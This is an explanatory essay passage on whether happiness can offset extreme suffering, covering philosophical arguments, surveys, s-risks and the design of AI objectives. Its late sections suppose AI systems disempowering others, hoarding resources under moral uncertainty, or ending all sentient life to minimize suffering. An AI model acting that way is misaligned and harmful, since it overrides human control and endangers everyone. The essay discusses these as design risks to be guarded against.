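| Bliss versus Torture | Everyone has a century of bliss, then a pinprick | One person has a century of torture, the rest a neutral century | Archimedean negative utilitarianism | About 3.16 trillion |
| Torture for Micro Pleasures | Everyone has a neutral century, then a micro pain | One person has a century of torture, the rest 50 years of micro pains and 50 of micro pleasures, then two micro pleasures | Classical utilitarianism | About 1.05 trillion |
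| Torture for Everyone for Micro Pleasures | Everyone has a neutral century | One person has a century of torture, the rest 50 years of torture and 50 of equally intense pleasure, then one micro pleasure | Classical utilitarianism | About 3.16 trillion |

In the last case, the first option has a total of zero. In the second option, the person tortured for a century has −3.16 trillion. Everyone else has −1.58 trillion from torture, +1.58 trillion from intense pleasure and +1 from the micro pleasure, which comes to +1. With N people, the total is N − 1 minus 3.16 trillion, which is positive once N passes about 3.16 trillion. A world of that size contains about 158 trillion person-years of torture. If the torture and the matching pleasure were a thousand times more intense, the required population would be only a thousand times larger.

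Gustafsson argues that the blissful option in Bliss versus Torture is better by almost any standard, because it is more equal, contains less torture, is better for the worst-off, and seems overwhelmingly in everyone's interest. Vinding claims the first three advantages for the neutral option in both replies, and thinks most people would also prefer to live in the neutral world. In a footnote, Gustafsson considers essentially the first of these replies and objects that if a micro pleasure is as intense as a pinprick, it must be able to outweigh one, and that anyone who doubts this may be imagining too weak a pleasure.

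Vinding says that this begs the question, because a negative utilitarian could equally say that a pain that pleasure can outweigh is not a genuine pain. Gustafsson's claim that bliss followed by a pinprick is in everyone's interest also begs the question, because it assumes that bliss can compensate for the pinprick. Vinding notes that Epicureans and many Buddhists would deny this. Each argument therefore depends on a judgement about a single life that the other side rejects.

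One problem is that "equally intense" has two meanings. It could mean that the pleasure exactly compensates for the pain. Gustafsson is then right by definition, but it remains an open question whether any pleasure is as intense as torture. It could also mean that the two experiences feel equally strong. Such a pleasure may well exist, but we cannot assume that it compensates for the torture. Classical utilitarians need some further reason to believe that every pain has a pleasure that can compensate for it. Vinding asks for such a reason in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection"*, which questions what justifies any moral symmetry between happiness and suffering.

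Vinding points out that Bliss versus Torture does not count against lexical views that treat torture as worse than any number of pinpricks. But a lexical minimalist who rejects excellent lives because of a headache must also prefer a neutral century for everyone to a century of bliss followed by a painful pinprick. A lexical threshold view avoids this because it allows bliss to outweigh a pinprick.

 

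### Is there a threshold?

Gustafsson argues separately against lexical thresholds. In outcome C, everyone has a century of pure bliss, and then one person has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In outcome D, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. If severe pain has priority over all lesser pain, D is better than C, however many people there are.

Alexander makes a similar objection in the form of a mugging. Someone threatens to put one person through extreme suffering unless you inflict barely less than extreme suffering on a million others. If extreme suffering has absolute priority, you must agree, however many victims the mugger adds. Applying the threshold to the total suffering in the world instead would mean that, once the total is high enough, it is wrong to poke someone with a paperclip in exchange for ice cream, because even a leg that somebody broke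 10,000 years ago counts toward that total.

Vinding suggests that defenders of a sharp threshold could accept D by placing the threshold between mild discomfort and genuine pain. Some people think that no amount of mild discomfort is as bad as one genuine pain, and they could accept a century of discomfort for everyone to prevent one such pain. Vinding adds that nearly every theory has a sharp break somewhere, since even classical utilitarians hold that one barely perceptible pain is worse than any number of neutral experiences.

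Neither point helps much. People who give priority to extreme suffering put the line close to torture, so for them everyone in D endures a century of near-torture. The example of discomfort does not make that easier to accept. The comparison with neutral experiences fails because those experiences have no disvalue to add up, whereas the pains in D are very bad.

Vinding's other reply is that the threshold need not be sharp, so that no degree of pain has priority over the one just below it. This avoids Gustafsson's case. But suppose ten steps lead from torture down to a mild ache, and at each step 1,000 of the milder pains are at least as bad as one of the more severe. By transitivity, 1,000 to the power of 10 mild aches are then at least as bad as one case of torture. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to say that at some steps there is no definite answer about which side is worse,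 either because "extreme" is vague or because the two sides are incomparable. This is a reasonable view of suffering, but it leaves the defender without clear guidance in cases near the threshold.

Bergman proposes that the happiness needed to compensate for suffering grows without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold, so the amount required doesn't jump suddenly from modest to infinite. In reply to Alexander, Bergman adds that suffering that is barely less than extreme may feel very different from extreme suffering, and that a series of reductions need not lead from one to the other. For example, if you start at 1 and subtract a third, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh and so on, you never get below a half.

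The threshold looks less arbitrary if the happiness needed to offset suffering rises as the suffering approaches it, but the suffering of any finite number of people just below the threshold still counts for less than that of one person above it. The series of reductions is also a poor model for pain that depends on something like the temperature of water, which we can lower by a whole degree at a time. Bergman has acknowledged that objections of this kind are the strongest, and has become less confident that some suffering cannot be offset.

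### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2024) argues that no number of good lives can make up for one tortured life. This supports a lexical threshold view rather than minimalism. On such a view, a world of tortured and barely good lives is worse than an empty world. If a world of excellent lives is better than an empty one, it is also better than the world with the tortured lives. Someone can therefore reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion without becoming a minimalist.

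The argument has five premises:

| Premise | What it states | Cost of giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other | Some populations are incomparable |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Rankings can go round in circles |
| Separability | People whom a choice does not affect make no difference to the ranking | The fortunes of ancient Egyptians can bear on whether to have children |
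| No Reverse Repugnant Conclusion | Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones | Enough slightly bad lives may be worse than any number of tortured ones |
| Outweighability | For any group of good lives, and any negative welfare level, adding the group along with enough lives at that level makes things worse | Some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones |

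Completeness is probably the easiest of the first three to give up, but doing so achieves little, because the proof uses it only to move from many tortured lives to a single one. Without it, there is still some number of tortured lives that no number of good lives can outweigh.

A classical utilitarian will object to the fourth premise, because her view implies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen acknowledges that this premise is already lexical, so the argument gives a convinced Archimedean no new reason to change her mind. It is aimed at people who think that no amount of mild suffering is as bad as torture but that happiness can still make up for torture, and it shows that they cannot easily hold both views.

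She might try to avoid ranking many tortured lives against a vast number of slightly bad ones by calling them incomparable. But Mogensen shows that if she keeps the other premises, a future with enough tortured lives is still never at least as good as no further lives at all, however many blissful lives it also contains.

Her best option is to reject Outweighability. It fails in the two-score model of Haydn and the oyster, because a life that scores well on higher goods outweighs any number of lives that are bad only in lower ones. Mogensen thinks that whether the world is good on balance could depend on whether Outweighability is true. Roughly 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, and many animals die soon after birth. If most of these lives are slightly bad and Outweighability is true, they could easily outweigh everything good in human lives, but they need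 not if Outweighability is false.

Mogensen does not find it intuitive in itself that happiness cannot make up for extreme suffering. Some philosophers support this conclusion with Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Some citizens leave the city, but this does nothing for the child, so Mogensen suggests that we admire them for refusing to be complicit in a wrong. Mogensen then considers a case where the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness does not depend on her misery, but rescuing her would require destroying that happiness. In this case, Mogensen no longer has the intuition that the rescue should go ahead.

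In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding objects that the child's misery is mild compared with the worst suffering, and that destroying a city may be bad for reasons other than the loss of happiness. Vinding would rather ask whether it would be good to create both the happy people and the tortured one in a world with nobody in it. This is a better test because it involves neither complicity nor destruction. It also removes most of what makes the story powerful, and people's answers are likely to vary much more.

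### What surveys show

In November 2015, Brian Tomasik asked about extreme suffering in Reducing Suffering's *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare*, which produced 99 usable responses. He described a genie who offers extra years of happy, youthful and interesting life to anyone who first agrees to burn in flames for one minute. Respondents could choose one of four ranges of years, the highest from 15 to a trillion trillion trillion, or say that they would refuse however many years were offered. About 45 per cent said they would refuse.

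With a sample this small, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Tomasik also lists flaws in the question. Respondents may have distrusted the genie, expected permanent burns, been influenced by the enormous numbers offered as answers, or not wanted to live much longer anyway. About 45 per cent refused any number, while about 55 per cent named a range they would accept, so the survey supports offsetting at least as much as its denial.

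*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. They also thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which is hard to reconcile with minimalism. The philosopher William MacAskill describes the judgements about creating people as symmetrical, but *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that this fits the answers to only one question. Even the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes the general asymmetry in these experiments as weak.

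A pilot study for the same project found a stronger asymmetry. The researchers asked 172 participants how many generally happy people a new world with ten generally suffering people would need before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, or a hundred happy people for each one who suffers. This ratio is still finite, so it would not block the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

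The most extreme answers come from a pilot by Rozin and Royzman with only 14 participants, which Caviola and colleagues describe. Participants were asked whether they would press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their mind. But someone can refuse to hurt a stranger for other people's pleasure without believing that the resulting world would be worse.

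Surveys like these can show that some philosophers are wrong to claim that everyone shares their intuitions, but they are poor evidence about whether anything can compensate for torture. Most of the questions are about people who are generally happy or unhappy, and respondents who want a high ratio may be picturing mild happiness and severe misery. The participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments also judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, which most moral philosophers reject. Participants preferred the population with the better total more strongly when they were prompted to reflect, so at least some of these first reactions are not settled views.

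## What follows for risks of vast suffering and for the values given to AI

Whether happiness can make up for torture matters most in practice if the future could contain a great deal of both. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, however much happiness exists alongside it. An s-risk can therefore come about in a future that an offsetting view rates as excellent.

### Astronomical stakes

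In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a civilization that settled other galaxies could support an astronomical number of lives. Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, asks whether we would allow astronomical amounts of extreme suffering in order to create astronomical amounts of happiness. On an Archimedean offsetting view, the answer can be yes, since space might have room for enough happiness to outweigh the suffering. A future with vast suffering could then count as a success, and as better than a smaller future with none.

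In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) uses a figure of ten billion trillion stars for the part of the universe we can affect. As a rough illustration, suppose ten billion people live around each star, and one in a million has a terrible life (welfare −100) while the rest have excellent lives (+100). That makes 100 trillion trillion terrible lives, hundreds of trillions of times the number of humans who have ever lived. Under total utilitarianism, this future has 99.9998 per cent of the value it would have if every life were excellent, and it is far better than a future with only excellent lives but half as many stars.

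Critics object that finding the Very Repugnant Conclusion counterintuitive is different from thinking that happiness can never offset extreme suffering. In the Very Repugnant Conclusion, many almost worthless benefits outweigh everything else. Many people no longer find the trade repugnant if the barely good lives are replaced with wonderful ones, with a billion of them for every terrible life. They could hold a lexical offsetting view on which trivial happiness can never outweigh torture, and still welcome such a future. The critics add that a future of mostly barely good lives is unlikely.

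The last point is less certain than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, for a given amount of resources, the best future on the total view might consist of vast numbers of beings with comparatively low welfare, so a civilization guided by that view could aim for such a future. But the main objection is correct. Ajantaival's worry is about any happiness making up for extreme suffering, whether the happy lives are wonderful or barely good. If someone thinks that enough wonderful lives can make up for torture, astronomical numbers give her no reason to change her mind.

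The disagreement affects what people should work on now. Ajantaival would prioritize avoiding the worst futures over expanding into space. MacAskill estimates that, given our uncertainty about ethics, bads should get about four to ten times as much weight as goods. In the example, a weight of ten lowers the value of the future only to 99.9989 per cent of the maximum. Partly for this reason, MacAskill tentatively suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks. MacAskill's other reasons are that missed opportunities for good will probably be more common than the creation of bads, and that s-risks are hard to reduce. On a view that gives extreme suffering lexical priority, it doesn't matter how common missed opportunities are, because no number of them is as bad as an s-risk.

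### Futures with a ceiling on value

Moorhouse and MacAskill examine offsetting more closely in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays in the series. They ask how hard it would be to reach a future at least half as good as the best one we could feasibly achieve. Part of their answer concerns views that put a ceiling on how much good humanity can do. Such a view can value the goods and bads separately and then add the results, or it can subtract the bads from the goods and value what remains.

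Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to one with five units of good and none of bad. For illustration, let x units of good have a value of x/(x + 1), which never reaches 1, and let x units of bad have a value of −x/(x + 1).

| Future | Valued separately | Valued jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

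The joint method favours the future with some bad in it, while the separate method favours the one without. The joint method ranks known outcomes exactly as total utilitarianism does, because a larger surplus of good always gets a higher value. It therefore implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, despite the ceiling. Oddly, it also implies that if a future contains a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to cancel them, adding one utopia around a single star lifts the whole future from no better than extinction to nearly as good as possible.

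The separate method can avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but it makes the value of the future extremely sensitive to suffering. Suppose a utopia around one star achieves at least half of the maximum possible value, and bads count as much as goods. If a civilization settles every star system we can affect and devotes one part in ten billion trillion of its resources to bads, the bads use one star system's worth of resources and cancel at least half of the maximum value.

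Bads matter even more if their disvalue has no limit, as Moorhouse and MacAskill find plausible. In one of their illustrations, the best feasible future has a value of 1 and the worst has a value of −10,000. If the best future is otherwise certain, a chance of about one in 10,000 of the worst is enough to make extinction preferable. Limiting the disvalue of suffering would reduce this effect, but near the limit the separate method could imply that we should add any amount of suffering to gain a few more goods.

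### Giving a machine a ranking of worlds

These disagreements become a design problem if someone has to give an AI system a ranking of outcomes to act on. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense of one that ranks all outcomes from worse to better. Such systems include autonomous weapons, tools that allocate scarce medical care, and open-ended AI that acts without its designers' input.

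The argument starts from Arrhenius's 2000 impossibility theorem. The Very Repugnant Conclusion does not appear in that theorem, but the reasoning applies to any proof in which plausible principles produce a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Every complete and transitive ranking must violate at least one of those principles.

Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't solve this, because people's answers to a series of pairwise questions contain the same conflict. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't solve it either, because a rate that looks sensible for today's population could let total welfare far outweigh the average once technology allows a much larger population. Designers could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build that choice into a machine when people agree so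 little about which one to accept.

Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain instead. One way is to let the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. It must then leave at least two comparisons in the cycle undecided, because if it decided all but one, the last would follow by transitivity. Another way is to give the system probabilities that one outcome is better than another. Any definite ranking violates at least one principle in the cycle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n comparisons, at least one principle therefore has a probability of at least 1/n of being violated, which is 25 per cent for a cycle of four.

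This limit is very weak for the Very Repugnant Conclusion because the proof moves from excellent lives to terrible ones in a huge number of small steps. With a million steps, a system can be about 99.9999 per cent sure of each one and just as sure that the Very Repugnant Conclusion is false. It is then like someone who is certain that the scale of suffering has a break somewhere but has no idea where.

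A system also needs a rule for acting on its uncertain objective. One rule Eckersley suggests is to take the option most likely to be best if it beats the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. Suppose the system gives equal probability to three rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It is then two-thirds confident that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that C is better than A. These probabilities meet Eckersley's limit exactly. But if the system faces the options in pairs, its choices will form a cycle, unless the required margin is more than a third, in which case it will always ask for supervision.

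The rule also ignores how much better or worse the outcomes are. A system might be 70 per cent confident that a large, happy world with some torture in it is slightly better than a smaller world without any, and 30 per cent confident that it is catastrophically worse. The rule could still favour the world with the torture.

Taking the stakes into account requires a common scale for rival moral theories, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90 per cent chance of a utopia limited to our solar system, to a gamble that offers a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. One way of setting this scale makes the gamble far worse than extinction, while another makes it much better than the cautious option. Averaging the theories on any such scale would also produce a complete ranking of outcomes, which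 is what Eckersley wanted to avoid.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that those with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture is doubtful, because power is useful under almost any ranking of outcomes. An agent that is unsure which ranking is right may keep control of resources until it finds out.

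### Enriching the theory

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's 2019 post *The Very Repugnant Conclusion* does not discuss AI, but a designer of AI objectives could follow its advice. Armstrong writes that when a theory approves of morally wrong outcomes, you should "enrich your moral theory rather than twisting your moral judgements". One reader replied that when a snap judgement conflicts with a considered theory, it takes work to find out which is mistaken.

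The readers' proposals show how hard it is to enrich a theory. One proposed that each additional happy or suffering person should count for less when there are already many. Another pointed out that this only increases the numbers needed, unless the total approaches a limit. A third suggestion was a form of rank-discounted utilitarianism, which implies the XVRC. Enriching a theory may still improve it, but adding considerations cannot make incompatible principles compatible.

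Enriching a theory to avoid one repugnant conclusion can also create another. *Eigenism* (2026), an ethics proposed for a future shared by humans and AI, counters Parfit's conclusion by measuring how much distinctive information each person carries about an existing community. Strangers with little connection to the community mostly duplicate one another's information. If the community has N members and M strangers arrive, the strangers' combined contribution is proportional to M/(N + M), which never exceeds 1. With ten billion members, ten billion strangers contribute half of the maximum, and 990 billion contribute 99 per cent of it. Barely happy newcomers therefore cannot outweigh the community by numbers alone. But if the same formula applies to strangers in agony, there is also a limit to how bad their combined suffering can be, and ten trillion victims count for hardly more than one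 trillion.

### The empty world

A system that only minimized suffering would pose the opposite danger. If it could permanently end all sentient life, nobody would be left to suffer, and by its own standard no future could be better. Philosophers call the corresponding objection to negative utilitarianism the world destruction argument. Ingemar Hedenius made it in Swedish in 1955, against his own view that goods cannot counterbalance certain evils, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. In one variant, the world has become a paradise in which only some mild, brief suffering remains, and negative utilitarianism implies that killing everyone painlessly would be right.

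Knutsson (2017) replies that classical utilitarianism has a similar implication. For example, suppose ten billion people live in a paradise at welfare +100, and none of them ever suffers. Someone can kill them all and replace them with ten billion new beings, perhaps sentient machines, at +101. This would raise total welfare by ten billion, so classical utilitarianism implies that the killing is right unless another option is better. It would be right even if the new beings suffered, as long as they had enough extra happiness.

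Knutsson finds this worse than the negative utilitarian's implication, because killing to prevent further harm is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when someone puts down an injured animal to end its pain. Creating happier beings, by contrast, seems a poor reason to kill anyone. This is a good reply to classical utilitarians who use the world destruction argument. It does not work against people who reject both theories because they believe killing innocent people is wrong even for a better outcome. It also does not address the objection that an empty world is not better than a paradise with one headache, since that objection does not depend on anyone being killed.

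*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all sentient life, basing it on needs instead of suffering. If people need to go on living, even a painless death is bad for them. But someone who never exists has no needs to frustrate, so if only frustrated needs count, there would still be nothing wrong with a world where nobody is born.

Minimalists also have practical reasons to oppose violence. Ajantaival distinguishes naive minimalism, which pursues a world without problems by any means, from sophisticated minimalism, which tries to minimize expected suffering over all time. A violent attempt to prevent suffering would probably backfire, because it would make minimalists untrustworthy partners, discredit their cause and weaken the norm of respecting other people's autonomy. Knutsson adds that an AI system that wiped out humanity might then spread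 through space and create many more sentient beings, which could increase suffering enormously.

These are strong reasons for people, who depend on allies and cannot be sure their plans will work. They would be much weaker for an AI system that needed no allies and was confident it could end all life permanently. Classical utilitarians face the same problem with a system that could replace us with happier beings. In both cases, a designer who wants to rule out the killing needs a prohibition that holds even when the system calculates that breaking it would be best.

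### What language models answer

Developers have not had to write a population axiology into today's language models, but researchers can ask the models about moral dilemmas. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reports that models strongly reject harming some people to benefit others and strongly endorse impartial concern for everyone's welfare. It tested an earlier generation of models, and its dilemmas are not about population size. A model that refuses to hurt anyone for the greater good could still rank the world of the Very Repugnant Conclusion above a world of excellent lives.

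Raisonne's *Do LLMs prefer negative utilitarianism?* describes a small test closer to the question of offsetting. Four leading assistants had to choose between reducing suffering and increasing flourishing by a supposedly equal amount, and they consistently chose to reduce suffering. The article attributes this to a cluster of safety-related dispositions rather than a considered moral view. Even if the result holds up, it does not show that the assistants reject offsetting, because a weak negative utilitarian, who accepts offsetting, would make the same choices.
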